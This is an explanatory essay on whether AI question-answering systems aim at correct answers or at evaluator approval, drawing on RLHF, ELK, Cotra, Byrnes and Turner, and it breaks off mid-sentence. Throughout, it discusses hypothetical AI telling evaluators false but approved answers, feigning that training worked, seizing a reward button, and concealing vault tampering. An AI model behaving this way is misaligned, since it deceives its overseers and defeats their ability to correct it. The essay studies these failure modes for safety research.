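# Can a question-answering AI have answering as its goal, rather than pleasing those who judge its answers?

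## What would it mean for answering to be a system's goal?

A question-answering system, which researchers often call an oracle, is an AI whose only intended output is answers to questions people ask it in words. Today's chatbots also do other things, such as writing code and operating software, but people often use them as oracles, asking about a rash or a tenancy agreement and acting on the reply. In doing so, they assume that the system aims to answer correctly. It might, but it might equally give correct answers because its trainers rewarded answers they judged good. In that case, it may have learned to seek the trainers' approval, to predict their judgments, or just to produce text like the text they rewarded. All of these systems would give the same answers until they reached a question the trainers would judge wrongly, where only the system that aims at correct answers would still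 try to tell the user the truth.

### How a language model learns to answer

Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, a neural network learns to predict how documents such as books, news articles, code and forum threads continue from their openings. This requires knowledge of the subject matter as well as of phrasing. For example, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model*, continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires knowing how to multiply multi-digit numbers. The network therefore learns a good deal about the world.

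The model's target is still the likely continuation, whether or not it is true. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) gives an example. Asked what happens if you break a mirror, a weak model replies that the mirror is broken, while a stronger one replies that you get seven years of bad luck, because texts about broken mirrors tend to go on that way. If asked whether the superstition is true, the stronger model would probably reply that it is not, because texts that raise that question tend to end with a denial. In both cases it has the right information and is completing the text.

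Post-training turns this predictor into something that answers. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, describes the usual steps. Developers first continue the prediction training on good examples of instructions and responses. Human annotators then rank several of the model's responses to the same prompt. A separate network, the reward model, learns from thousands of these rankings to predict which response people would prefer. Finally, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores, limiting the changes so that it keeps its command of language. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the terms of *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), the reward model is the environment in this last step. The language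 model collects points from a learned imitation of people's evaluations, much as a game-playing program collects them from a game.

One variant drops the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the rankings. Another takes its rewards from an automatic check, such as a program that compares a sum with the known result. In each variant, the system learns from the judgements of an evaluator (the person or process that judges answers during training) rather than directly from the facts, and the evaluator can judge only by what it has access to. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) includes this limit in its formal definition of training, where the reward may be a function only of variables that the developers observe. Its example is a system that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind.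 The developers can reward a correct temperature because they have the measurement. The system may be able to infer the sunshine from the other readings, perhaps better than its developers can, but no reward can depend on the sunshine directly because nobody measured it.

### Final and instrumental goals

A system pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only because it leads to something else the system pursues. For a man walking to the station to catch a train, reaching the station is an instrumental goal, and he would stop walking if he learned the train was cancelled. In general, a system stops pursuing an instrumental goal once it no longer leads to the further goal. For answering to be a system's final goal, the system would have to keep answering well even when good answers brought it nothing else.

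A system whose final goal was to give replies could satisfy it with any reply at all, so people want an oracle's goal to be answering correctly. Saying that a system "wants" this need only mean that the correctness of the answer guides what the system does as circumstances change, so that it looks for another way to reach a correct answer when its usual method fails.

Means and ends already get mixed up in the rewards that people set. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, observe that reward functions often combine what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to it. In their simple example, even a slight mixture leads a system that optimises the reward to serve people's real ends badly. An evaluator could easily make this mistake by giving extra marks for a confident tone and plentiful citations because good answers often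 have them. Training would then push the system towards both, even where they have nothing to do with whether the answer is correct.

The goal might belong to the network or only to a character it simulates. Marks and colleagues hold that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to. On this account, it is sensible to ascribe goals to the Assistant, as we do to a person in a novel, but risky to ascribe them to the network. The Assistant might want to answer correctly while the network only continues a story about such an Assistant. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is, and in particular whether the network has some agency of its own. If it does, a sincere Assistant would be weak evidence about the system as a whole.

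### Truthful and honest

An answer is truthful if it matches the facts, and a system is honest if its answers match what it believes. Friedl and colleagues give both notions an exact form. Let Y be the matter in question, for instance whether a football player is offside. The answer "Y = y" is truthful exactly when Y really has the value y. It is honest exactly when the system's own model of the world makes y the most probable value, given what the system observes:

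Pr(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | observations), for every possible value y′.

Only the second definition refers to the system's own probabilities, so an answer can meet one definition and fail the other. Friedl and colleagues describe a referee who relies on linesmen who are 99% accurate. When the linesmen wrongly report an offside and the referee gives it, he is honest but his call is false. For the reverse case, Evans, in *Truthful and honest AI*, imagines a system that believes the Earth is flat but says it is round in order to do better on science quizzes. Its answer is truthful, but the system is dishonest. The quiz score doesn't reveal the dishonesty because it measures only whether the answer matches the facts.

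People dispute whether language models have beliefs in any full sense, but the formal definition requires only a model of the world that makes some things more probable than others. A more practical weakness is that the definition considers only a system's best guess. If one system gives a bridge a 51% chance of holding and another gives it 99%, both count as honest when they say it will hold, though the difference matters to a lorry driver about to cross. Friedl and colleagues accept this weakness because chatbots mostly make flat assertions instead of reporting probabilities.

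A system that aimed at truthful answers would ordinarily be honest too, because it would give the answer it expected to be true. The flat-Earth system is dishonest because it aims for a high score instead.

### Four reasons for a correct answer

In a 2021 guest post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, Ajeya Cotra compares the trainer of a powerful model to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child gets no references and can only watch how applicants perform in a trial the child designs. Three kinds of applicant perform well: saints, who want to help; sycophants, who want to please the child now; and schemers, who want the company's money and power to use as they like.

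Applied to an oracle, these become three reasons for giving a correct answer: the system wants to answer correctly, it wants approval, or it wants something else that approval serves. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, draws nearly the same distinctions. It contrasts an "intent-aligned" model, which acts on what its developers intend, with a "reward-seeker", which acts on what it believes its grader rewards. The reward-seeker may pursue approval for its own sake or to protect another objective, for example by avoiding modification. Intent-alignment differs slightly from wanting to answer correctly, since developers could intend flattering answers, but the two are equivalent for an oracle whose developers intend correct ones.

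Cotra's applicants all have motives, and she reports that optimists about AI find the comparison too human for that reason. They expect models to behave more like tools, or to act largely out of habit. A system could then give a correct answer without wanting anything, because training reinforced giving answers like it. *Reward is not the optimization target* states this idea most fully. When trainers reward an agent for picking up trash, the reward strengthens the computations that led to the act, such as recognising trash and moving towards it. Nothing in this process has to make the agent value the reward itself, and the essay concludes that agents of this sort will not come to value it "intrinsically and primarily".

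That conclusion looks too strong as a forecast about every system. Højmark and colleagues note that mid-training versions of several leading models reason explicitly, unprompted, about what the grader wants. Reasoning about a grader is not the same as valuing its approval, but it does show that a model can come to represent the process that scores it. Even behaviour that looks calculating may still be habit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a companion post by the same researchers, gives the example of a model that marks difficult software tests to be skipped. The model might be following a narrow learned rule, without any thought of reward.

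### The cracked bridge

Suppose a roads authority trains an oracle to answer questions about its bridges. Inspectors survey each bridge and grade the oracle's answers against their findings. The oracle uses the same surveys, along with gauges inside the girders whose readings the inspectors cannot interpret.

When inspectors can establish a bridge's condition, all four reasons lead to the same answer. If the bridge is sound, "yes, it will bear the load" is correct, wins approval, serves whatever approval serves, and is what training reinforced. If a girder has visibly rusted through, the same is true of "no". The four reasons would agree however many such questions were asked. Cotra illustrates this with imaginary objects called thneebs. A network that has seen only red thneebs of a certain shape may have learned to identify them by colour or by shape, since either rule gives the correct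 result. People would expect it to use shape, but researchers find that networks usually use colour. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point about answers. If the questioner never makes a mistake, "right" and "wrong" marks fit the rule "tell the truth" and the rule "tell what the questioner thinks is the truth" equally well.

Suppose someone asks whether a particular bridge will hold a 40-tonne lorry. The gauge readings reveal a crack deep in a girder, and the system's model of the bridge predicts that the girder will fail. The inspectors cannot see the crack and would mark "yes" as correct.

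A system that wants to answer correctly says "no". It loses a mark, and the loss is no reason for it to answer differently.

A system that wants approval says "yes". It may be just as sure that the girder will fail, but the failure won't affect the approval it gets. "No" might please the inspectors more if they would revise their marks after a collapse, as the system expected, or if it could direct them to the crack and earn their thanks. The example therefore assumes that the mark is final and that the inspectors receive only the one word.

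If the system wants approval as a means to another end, it also says "yes", for as long as the mark matters to that end. Suppose the end is to avoid retraining. Once its trainers can no longer retrain it, approval no longer helps it avoid retraining, so it will give whatever answer suits its purposes then, and its past marks can't be used to predict that answer.

If a system has only habits, its answer depends on which habit training has strengthened. If training strengthened a path from the gauge readings to the answer, the system answers "no". If it strengthened a path from the things inspectors look at, such as rust and the sag of the deck, the system answers "yes". Researchers call a policy a direct translator if it puts the system's own picture of the world into words, and a human simulator if it works out what a human evaluator would say. Either could operate without a wish to inform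 or please anyone.

We can test a system with cases like the bridge, where it takes one answer to be true but a false answer would get a higher rating. A "yes" counts against the system only if it had registered the crack, because a system that misread its gauges would answer "yes" honestly. A "no" could come either from a system whose goal is to answer correctly or from one with a habit that happens to produce the correct answer.

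Højmark and colleagues refine the test by comparing two copies of a model that hold opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards. In the bridge example, both copies would see the same gauge readings, but one would believe that the inspectors will mark "yes" as correct and the other that they will mark "no". Both copies will say "no" if the system wants to answer correctly, and "yes" if it habitually goes by rust and sag. Their answers will differ if the system seeks approval, or if it habitually forecasts the inspectors' verdict. As Højmark and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison does not show whether approval is an end or a means. Testing that would require a case in which approval no longer led to anything else.

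If the inspectors could see the crack, they would mark "no" as correct, and a user would have little reason to care why the system said it. But people want an oracle for questions they cannot settle themselves, and on those questions the four reasons lead to different answers. Højmark and colleagues likewise find reward-seeking dangerous where oversight is missing, mistaken or without leverage. If the grader is flawed, a reward-seeker pursues what looks correct. Without a grader, what counts as approval is undefined, and nothing ties the system's behaviour to its developers' intentions any longer. Further training on checkable questions does not help much, since a reward-seeker that predicts its grader well earns full marks and leaves nothing for training to penalise.

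It therefore matters a lot which kind of system training tends to find, and Cotra describes a disagreement about this. Optimists think that rewarding honest answers where people can check them is reasonably likely to produce a model that also answers honestly where people are confused or mistaken, because a model that answers everything honestly is the easiest one for training to reach. Pessimists think that the schemer is easiest to reach and that the saint is an unnatural result. Cotra says most of the arguments on this subject rely on intuitions that people find hard to put into words. High marks on checkable questions can't settle the disagreement, because both camps predict them.

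## Why might answers be only a means of pleasing the evaluator?

Cotra's optimists and pessimists disagree about which kind of system training tends to find. Much of their disagreement turns on one step in an argument about motive, which begins with the way developers train a question-answering system and ends with a system that answers only to win approval. The argument runs:

1. In training, reward follows the evaluator's judgement of an answer, whether or not the answer is correct.
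2. The evaluator's judgement sometimes differs from the facts, as it does over the cracked bridge.
3. A capable system can work out what the evaluator will approve.
4. A capable system that learns from such rewards comes to value the evaluator's approval for its own sake.
5. A system whose only final goal is approval gives an answer only because it expects the answer to bring approval.

If a system's goal is to please those who judge its answers, each answer is only a means of getting their approval, and its truth matters only where it affects that approval.

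Premise 1 describes the training procedure, and premise 2 is hard to deny for the questions on which people most want an oracle's help. Premise 3 is plausible too, since Højmark and colleagues found models reasoning about what their graders want. Premise 5 follows from what it means for a goal to be instrumental. That leaves premise 4 to carry the weight. It moves from what the developers rewarded to what the system wants, and these can differ. A teacher who hands out sweets for reading may end up with a child who reads for sweets, or with one who loves books. (If the system wants approval only as a means to something else, premise 4 needs rewording, but the answer is still a means.)

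A system that wants approval for its answers has to understand them, because an evaluator judges an answer by its meaning. A password, by contrast, can work as a mere sound. A visitor who gives a sentry the password "marigold" isn't telling him anything about flowers, and any other word would do if the sentry accepted it. But a system that tells an inspector "the bridge will hold" to win his approval has to understand what the sentence means, and how he will take it, at least as well as a sincere speaker does. Its understanding of the question is therefore no evidence that it cares whether its answer is true.

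### Understanding people and caring what they mean

In 2013 two writers on AI risk, Rob Bensinger and Alexander Kruel (who posted online as XiXiDu), argued about whether a very capable system could understand people perfectly and still disregard what they meant. They were discussing superintelligent agents rather than oracles, but their dispute bears directly on premise 4.

Bensinger points out that a superintelligence could understand a wish and not care about fulfilling it. He imagines a man who summons a superintelligence, wishes for his values to be fulfilled, and finds himself in a heap of ashes. The man overlooks the possibility that it didn't care. He thinks this outcome is impossible because a superintelligence would be smart enough to understand the wish and powerful enough to grant it, and nobody made it hate him.

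Kruel thought this much less likely than it sounds. He argued that such a system, to work at all, would already have to care about many things, including having accurate beliefs and making plans that people would not detect. He asked why developers who could make it care about those things would find it harder to make it care about understanding and doing what people mean. He added that each generation of software has been better than the last at understanding what people mean and doing it, and that developers fix or abandon products that fail. He asked when this trend would break and produce software that understood people extremely well but served them worse than any earlier software.

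Bensinger replied that knowing a meaning does not make a system value it. A superintelligence could use an excellent model of someone's values to predict him without adopting any of those values. He added that a system acting on a factually false belief tends to run into trouble, which gives it a reason to correct the belief, whereas behaviour can only be wrong by somebody's standard. If the system doesn't share that standard, discovering that people dislike what it does gives it no reason to change. Another participant gave the example of a program that controls a tennis racket. It calculates the ball's path correctly, but a misplaced instruction makes it move the racket away from the ball, so a better calculation would only make it miss more reliably.

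Bensinger is right that understanding does not guarantee caring. But Kruel's question about the trend still has some force, because an AI's answers get corrected as well as its beliefs, and developers would soon give low scores to an oracle that ignored what its users meant. Part of Bensinger's case also depended on the assumption that programmers would have to write a goal into a simple early system before it could understand what they meant by it. Language models learn a great deal about what people mean in pre-training, before anyone rewards their answers. Training with rewards could in principle lead the network to pursue an idea of answering correctly that it already has. That makes Kruel's hope more reasonable than it was in 2013, though the network will also have an idea of what graders like, and could learn to pursue that instead.

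Kruel also argued that a system with the wrong goals would give itself away by misbehaving before it was clever enough to hide anything. In the same exchange, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described how a system could avoid giving itself away. Suppose a developer presses a reward button whenever a system acts morally. This works well while the system can't outwit him. Later, the system has a reason to tell him that the presses have made it moral, as his theory predicted, and later still it turns all available matter into reward-button circuitry.

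On this account, there is no early stage of clumsy deceit for the developer to catch, because good behaviour is the best way for a weak system to get the button pressed. The middle stage is the most relevant to an oracle, because "your training worked" is itself an answer that would please a developer. We therefore learn little about whether an oracle wants to answer correctly by asking it.

### Accurate beliefs and accurate assertions

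Almost any goal is easier to reach with accurate beliefs. An oracle that wants to warn drivers needs to know whether the girder will fail, and so does a saboteur who wants the bridge to collapse. Accurate assertions are useful for far fewer goals, because they help only if the speaker gains from the listener knowing the truth or from a reputation for telling it. Kruel's comparison fails here because a system may need to care about accurate beliefs to do anything well, but it doesn't similarly need to share them.

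A proposal in the 2013 exchange runs into this problem. One participant suggested penalising a system whenever it failed to predict its own actions or their consequences, which he thought would severely limit its capacity for deception. Bensinger objected that this would only penalise the system for deceiving itself, not others. The participant then explained that the system would have to publish its predictions, and that a third party would compare them with what happened. This would test the system's assertions, but only those about events the third party can observe.

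Suppose an oracle's only goal is approval, and it is asked about the cracked bridge. The inspectors give one mark for an answer that agrees with their own finding, and none otherwise. The oracle assigns probability *q* to the inspectors discovering the crack before they mark.

- If it answers "no", its expected mark is *q*.
- If it answers "yes", its expected mark is 1 − *q*.

The AI will say "no" only if *q* is greater than one half. Its confidence that the girder will fail matters only to the extent that it affects *q*. If it is 99% sure the girder will fail but thinks the inspectors have a one-in-ten chance of finding the crack, "yes" is worth 0.9 and "no" is worth 0.1.

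The calculation also explains why an approval-seeking oracle could be useful for years. Inspectors can raise *q* by using better instruments or by waiting to see what happens to the bridge before giving the mark. When they are likely to learn the truth in time, a true answer is more likely to win their approval. The problem is with questions where *q* stays low however hard people try, including many that people cannot answer without the oracle.

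### Why training might favour the approval-seeker

None of this shows that training would produce an oracle that wants approval. Cotra expects that it would, and her argument starts from the mistakes people make when they judge an AI. In one of her examples, developers reward an AI financial adviser when its customers make money. The adviser may learn to put customers into complicated Ponzi schemes, because the returns look excellent. An adviser that cared about the customers' real wealth would refuse, and would get less approval.

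How strongly such mistakes push a system towards pleasing its evaluators depends on whether it can predict them. Suppose evaluators mark 1,000 answers, 30 of them wrongly. If the 30 are random slips, such as pressing the wrong key, the true answer to every question is still the most likely to be marked correct, so a system that aims for approval will on average score no higher than one that aims to be correct. But if all 30 concern cracks deep inside girders, a system that predicts the inspectors' verdicts can score 1,000 while a truthful one scores 970. Training adjusts the system towards higher scores, so those 30 questions push it away from telling the truth.

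Correcting mistakes as they come to light only partly solves the problem. If the adviser's developers uncover a Ponzi scheme and give it a low score, the system might learn to avoid such schemes or only the kind that developers uncover, because the low score is consistent with both.

This argument shows that predictable mistakes count against complete truthfulness. It doesn't establish premise 4, because a system could earn the extra 30 marks without wanting approval. It might learn a narrow rule, such as "if there is no rust, say yes". Approval itself becomes the goal only if training strengthens something more general.

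### The reward button

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn by methods like the brain's, describes one way this could happen in *Reward button alignment* (2025). In his example, developers connect a system's reward to a button on a wall. The system estimates how good each situation or plan is and uses those estimates to decide what to do. When a reward arrives, learning raises the estimate for whatever came just before it. If the system can see someone press the button immediately before each reward, its estimate for button presses rises, and it starts to make plans that lead to them. Byrnes compares the effect to that of an addictive drug.

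He expects it to work under certain conditions. The developers must press the button a few times, since hearing about it would not create the desire, just as people don't become addicted to drugs by learning that they exist. The system should already understand the world fairly well. Any other drives, such as curiosity, must be absent or weaker than the reward from the button. And the developers must keep their promises about when they will press it, so that the system trusts them. He doesn't think this would take millions of presses, since someone who has eaten one delicious meal at a restaurant can plan how to return, booking a table and finding a new bus route when the road is closed.

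Once the system wants the button pressed, its developers can get it to do work by promising to press the button in return. In Byrnes's example, the developer gives the system $100,000 and promises to press the button if he can later withdraw $1 billion from the same account. He will wait a year after the withdrawal before pressing it, while lawyers and accountants look for lawbreaking and other "funny business". Like waiting to see whether the bridge falls, the delay lets the developer learn the truth before deciding on the reward. Byrnes thinks this could produce a great deal of useful work until the system became able to manipulate the developer or seize the button. He expects that to happen eventually, so he calls the overall plan terrible.

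The plan fails sooner when the work is answering a hard question. Suppose the developer asks for a way to make advanced AI safe and promises to press the button if he likes the reply. *Reward button alignment* notes that the system might produce a plan that convinces him but wouldn't work. Experts already disagree sharply about what makes a good safety plan, and outsiders find it very hard to tell who is right. An accountant can't check the plan a year later. In the earlier terms, *q* is low, and a persuasive answer is worth more to the system than a correct one.

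The button story fits today's language models only loosely. It depends on the system seeing the button pressed just before the reward, but a language model sees no press because its score comes only after it has finished its answer. Byrnes considers a similar arrangement for his own kind of system, in which the developers would pause it after it sent an email, score the email, and deliver the reward as it resumed. He expects that sending a good email would then feel satisfying in itself, much as swallowing food does to a hungry person.

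This could help with an oracle, which might come to want to give the answer rather than to win the evaluator's approval. But it would be satisfied by giving the kind of answer that scores well, and that could include a convincing false answer. Byrnes still rejects the arrangement because he expects the system to want to copy itself onto the internet and gain power there.

### Rewards that depend only on behaviour

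Byrnes has a more general argument that doesn't need a visible button. He calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on what a system visibly does and on the state of the world. A mark for an answer is a reward of this kind. He contrasts such rewards with those behind human morality, which he thinks depend partly on what happens inside our heads. For example, a person can feel ashamed of a motive that nobody else has noticed.

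Suppose a system earns a mark for saying something it believes. Sooner or later it will get the same mark for saying something it is only 95% sure of, then something it is only 90% sure of, and so on down. Because the marks depend on what the system says and never on whether it believes it, Byrnes expects it to end up preferring to say such things regardless of whether it believes them. This is a serious problem for honesty, which requires answers to match beliefs.

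The argument from behaviour does not by itself show that training favours insincerity. If a sincere answer and an insincere one get the same mark, training favours neither, and a system that began by saying what it believed could carry on doing so. Training favours insincerity only when the evaluator is predictably wrong, because saying what one doesn't believe then gets a higher mark. The argument therefore depends on Cotra's argument from mistaken judgements.

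Byrnes argued both sides of the question before deciding that such rewards would lead to scheming. A good point on the optimistic side is that an action can come to seem worthwhile without being rewarded every time. People keep checking their phones for messages of approval, for example, although most checks turn up nothing. Similarly, if helpful answers usually earn reward, being helpful could come to seem good to the system even though they sometimes lose marks. On the pessimistic side, a capable system will notice the exceptions and learn what really causes the reward. A person who has always enjoyed brownies will refuse one he knows is poisoned. A system that has seen many wrongly marked answers could likewise learn to aim at what the evaluator rewards and to ignore helpfulness when the two conflict.

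Byrnes makes these claims about a kind of AI that nobody has built yet, and he thinks the danger is less clear for language models. He thinks most of their behaviour comes from imitating human text, and that reward then adjusts it. If he is right, there is less reason for reassurance as developers rely more on reward.

### Reward as a cause of wanting

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* contains the strongest reply to premise 4. Turner argues that reward shapes an agent's thinking during training, as a chisel shapes stone, and that the agent need not come to want reward. An agent rewarded for picking up trash may end up caring about trash.

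A participant in the 2013 exchange had already worked through a similar case, in which a robot arm writes numbers on a blackboard and a person presses a button to reward it for writing primes. The learning procedure gradually builds a model of how the arm moves, how digits are read and whether a number is prime. The robot then chooses the movements that score best under this model. Pressing the button itself scores nothing, because that puts no primes on the board. The robot might even avoid the button if it could foresee that the reward would retrain it to do something else.

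His opponent replied that the learning procedure would still be running. If the arm knocked against the button by accident, the reward would make the robot more likely to repeat whatever it had just done. Whether the robot came to want the button would then depend on whether it ever pressed it. People control some of their desires by never trying the thing they might come to want. Someone who never smokes will never crave cigarettes, however much he knows about nicotine. Byrnes accepts that an AI could protect its existing goals by avoiding experiences that would change them.

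He doubts, though, that a system in training could avoid wrongly marked answers. It can leave a button alone, but it doesn't choose which questions its evaluators get wrong, and it will meet many of them. This seems to be the main disagreement between him and Turner. Turner's account offers a partial answer, because reward can strengthen only what the system does. If an oracle always answered "no" when it detected a crack, the inspectors would sometimes mark it down wrongly, but they would never have a false "yes" to reward. In practice, developers have a language model try out varied answers during training, so a false "yes" will sometimes appear and be rewarded. The reward might then strengthen a general tendency to work out what the inspectors believe, or only a habit of saying "yes" about bridges of that type. Premise 4 requires the general tendency, and also requires it to develop into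 a desire for approval.

Evolution offers some support for Turner. It favoured people who left descendants, yet people use contraception, because it gave them desires for other things. In the same way, training could favour answers that win approval without producing a desire for approval. Turner's reply therefore blocks the inference that the oracle will seek approval, but it doesn't show that the oracle will want to answer correctly. The oracle might end up attached to whatever went along with reward in training, such as a confident tone.

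### What each side expects of an oracle

The two views lead to different predictions when an oracle learns something new about its evaluators. Suppose the roads authority announces that inspectors will now mark answers by a new manual, and the oracle can tell that the manual is wrong about a certain kind of weld. If the oracle wants approval, it should start giving the manual's answers about those welds as soon as it reads the announcement. If reward has only shaped its habits, or has given it some other goal, it should keep answering as before until enough marks under the new manual have changed it.

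The views also differ on what happens when marking stops. An oracle that wants approval loses its usual reason for answering checkable questions correctly, while an oracle of the kind Turner describes should keep the answering habits it learned in training, including any bad ones.

They also differ on what to expect as an oracle improves. If premise 4 is true, an oracle that gets better at modelling its evaluators should make fewer mistakes on questions they can check and more on questions they predictably get wrong. Kruel's argument implies that as AIs get better at understanding people, they will also keep getting better at doing what people mean. Turner's account is compatible with either result, because in that account the outcome depends on which computations led to the rewards. This makes the account harder to refute, but also less useful for predicting what any particular oracle will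 do.

Cotra and Byrnes give good reasons to think that training could produce an oracle that wants approval, and Turner gives good reasons to think that it need not. Argument alone can't settle how often training will produce such an oracle, so experiments that separate approval from truth matter. Refuting premise 4 also wouldn't be enough to show that an oracle's answers are trustworthy, since an oracle with no wish to please could still say "yes" out of habit whenever the deck looks sound.

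## Can a system say what evaluators expect without wanting to please them?

An oracle could give the answers its evaluators expect because it has learned to reason as they do. It would then make the same mistakes they make, without wanting to please anyone. In 2021 Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, drew a distinction that covers such cases. It is based on what an oracle's answers depend on rather than what the oracle wants.

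### Two policies that pass the same training

Christiano imagines developers who train one AI both to make money and to answer questions about what is happening in the world. To train it to answer, they pick questions that people can answer reliably and teach the AI to give the answers people gave. Suppose the AI later infers that a company's executives have been in talks for a month, expects a merger, and buys shares. A user then asks what is going on at the company. Under what Christiano calls the intended policy, the AI mentions the talks, because it answers from all the knowledge it uses in trading.

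Under the instrumental policy, the AI gives whatever answer would score well in training. The simplest way to do that is to predict what a person would have answered. Nobody outside the company has heard of the talks, so the AI doesn't mention them. If the developers had trained it on people's choices between pairs of answers, the AI would instead give the answer people would choose. In both versions, the AI answers well only where doing so earns a good score.

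A policy is only a rule for getting from a question to an answer, so an instrumental policy need not involve an ulterior motive, though the word "instrumental" suggests one. A direct translator follows the intended policy, and a human simulator follows the simplest form of the instrumental policy. Researchers still use both terms, for example in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026).

### The diamond in the vault

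*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) compares the two using an imaginary AI that guards a diamond. The vault has a camera and many devices for stopping robbers, but people don't know how to operate the devices well. A neural network called the predictor takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge some of these predicted videos, another model learns to predict their judgements, and the AI searches for actions that lead to videos people would like. Many of the plans it finds are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people have to judge them mainly by the video.

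The search could therefore select a plan that ends with the diamond gone and the camera still showing it. The predictor would have to represent the trick in some form to predict what the camera would show once it stopped showing the real room. For example, if a robber puts a screen with a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and the predictor correctly forecasts that the screen will tear a week later, it must represent the screen.

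To get at this knowledge, the developers attach a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal workings and answers questions in words. They train it on scenarios simple enough for people to understand completely, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and its attempts at tampering are obvious. Then they ask it about the plans of a stronger AI. The two kinds of reporter would answer the question "Is the diamond still on its pedestal?" as follows.

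| What happens in the vault | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber takes it behind a convincing screen | A diamond | No | Yes |

The training scenarios resemble the first two rows. The developers need the reporter for the third.

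Christiano and colleagues explain the difference between the direct translator and the human simulator by supposing that the predictor and the people each use a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The people's network has a variable for where the diamond is. The predictor's network might instead have a variable for each point in space that records what is there. The direct translator searches those points until it finds the diamond, then sets the people's variable to "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

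The human simulator's method can be written as a formula. In the notation of *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, an idealised person who sees observations ω and hears a question q gives the answer

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)).

Here s is a possible course of events as people would describe it, and O(s) is what they would observe if it happened. The person considers every course of events that fits the observations, weighs each by its probability, and puts the result into words. The formula already assumes perfect reasoning, so a more careful reasoner would do no better. But the observations are the only information about the vault that the formula uses. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe two worlds, one with the diamond safe and one with the diamond stolen and the camera hacked. The observations are identical in both, so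 the human simulator has to give the same answer.

Christiano and colleagues count a reporter's wrong answer as a failure of this kind only if the model understands the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the model knows that it is wrong. They have no formal definition of knowledge, but if a model correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event took place, they treat this as strong evidence that it knows its answer is wrong. The third row of the table meets this standard, but an answer about whether a chair is still the same chair after someone has gradually replaced its parts might not.

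### Why copying people may be simpler

If the evaluators make no mistakes, marks alone can't determine whether training produces the translator or the simulator. Friedl and colleagues prove a formal result about feedback of this kind. Astral Codex Ten compares the choice to a coin toss, but the two outcomes may not be equally likely, because training tends to reach some solutions more easily than others that score equally well. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible at first sight that this favours the translator. The predictor already understands the vault, and putting that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer.

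Christiano originally worried that the AI might already have a model of people. An AI that trades shares needs to predict how investors and executives will behave, and it can use the same machinery to predict how a person would answer a question. It may need new machinery to put its own knowledge into words, especially if its concepts are unlike ours. For example, it might forecast a country's politics from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes. If someone then asked what a particular minister believed, the AI would have to work out something it had never had a reason to work out before.

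Christiano and colleagues later made the argument without assuming that the AI models people beforehand. At first the translator looks simpler, because it only has to specify where each human concept appears in the predictor, whereas a simulator has to contain the whole human picture of the world and a way to reason with it. But the translator may have to grow with the predictor, while the human picture stays the same size. Suppose someone asks how many people are in the vault. If the predictor represents solid bodies, the translator can count them. If it represents molecules, the translator must first work out which molecules make up a body. Atoms would require a further step, and fields another.

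One small example is set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The people in this world see only the number of living cells in each large block, and they have learned how much certain objects add to the count and how those objects move. The predictor keeps track of every cell. To report that an object is present, the translator needs the exact pattern of cells that makes it up, while the simulator needs only the people's rules about how objects behave. A five-cell pattern takes very little space to store. For an object of a million cells, the translator needs a description of all million, but a rule such as "it moves diagonally" may be hardly longer than before.

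Let S be the size of the simulator and T(n) the size of the translator for a predictor of size n. The translator is simpler as long as T(n) < S. In the second version of the argument, S is fixed and nothing obvious limits how large T(n) can become, so the simulator is simpler for a large enough predictor. If the AI can also reuse a model of people it already has, S is smaller, so the simulator becomes simpler at a lower n.

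Christiano and colleagues look for methods that would work whatever the AI turned out to be like, so they reject a method as soon as they find one plausible case where it fails. They make no claim about how often such cases would occur, and they admit that the example with molecules and fields isn't realistic. But their Game of Life example shows that a translator can be the larger of the two even when the correct translation is obvious.

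Pre-training on human text gives language models a lot of machinery for predicting what people say, which makes S small, but it also teaches them people's concepts, which may make T small. Christiano and colleagues think it possible that language models mostly use human concepts, though much of what they see inside the models is unrecognisable to them. The argument is more worrying for an AI that learns from measurements people can't interpret. An oracle for bridges might find a pattern in its gauge readings that reliably comes before a collapse and matches nothing in an engineering textbook. Translating that pattern into "the girder is cracked" could be difficult, while predicting what an inspector would conclude from rust and sag could be fairly easy.

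### What happens when the labels are wrong

Predictable mistakes by the evaluators favour the human simulator, as they do the approval-seeker in Cotra's argument. Suppose the evaluators label 1,000 training scenarios from the vault and confidently get 20 wrong, because a reflection makes the empty pedestal look occupied whenever a certain lamp is on. A direct translator loses 20 marks for saying the pedestal is empty, while a human simulator loses none because it gives the answer the evaluators expect.

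The simulator doesn't need to represent approval, or even the fact that anyone is grading its answers. A system that judged the vault by the video, as the evaluators do, would make the same mistake for the same reason.

The labels and the preference for simplicity can pull in opposite directions. A simple way to weigh them is to suppose that training minimises the number of marks lost plus λ times the size of the reporter, where λ sets how much size matters. (Christiano and colleagues consider penalties of this general form.) The totals are then:

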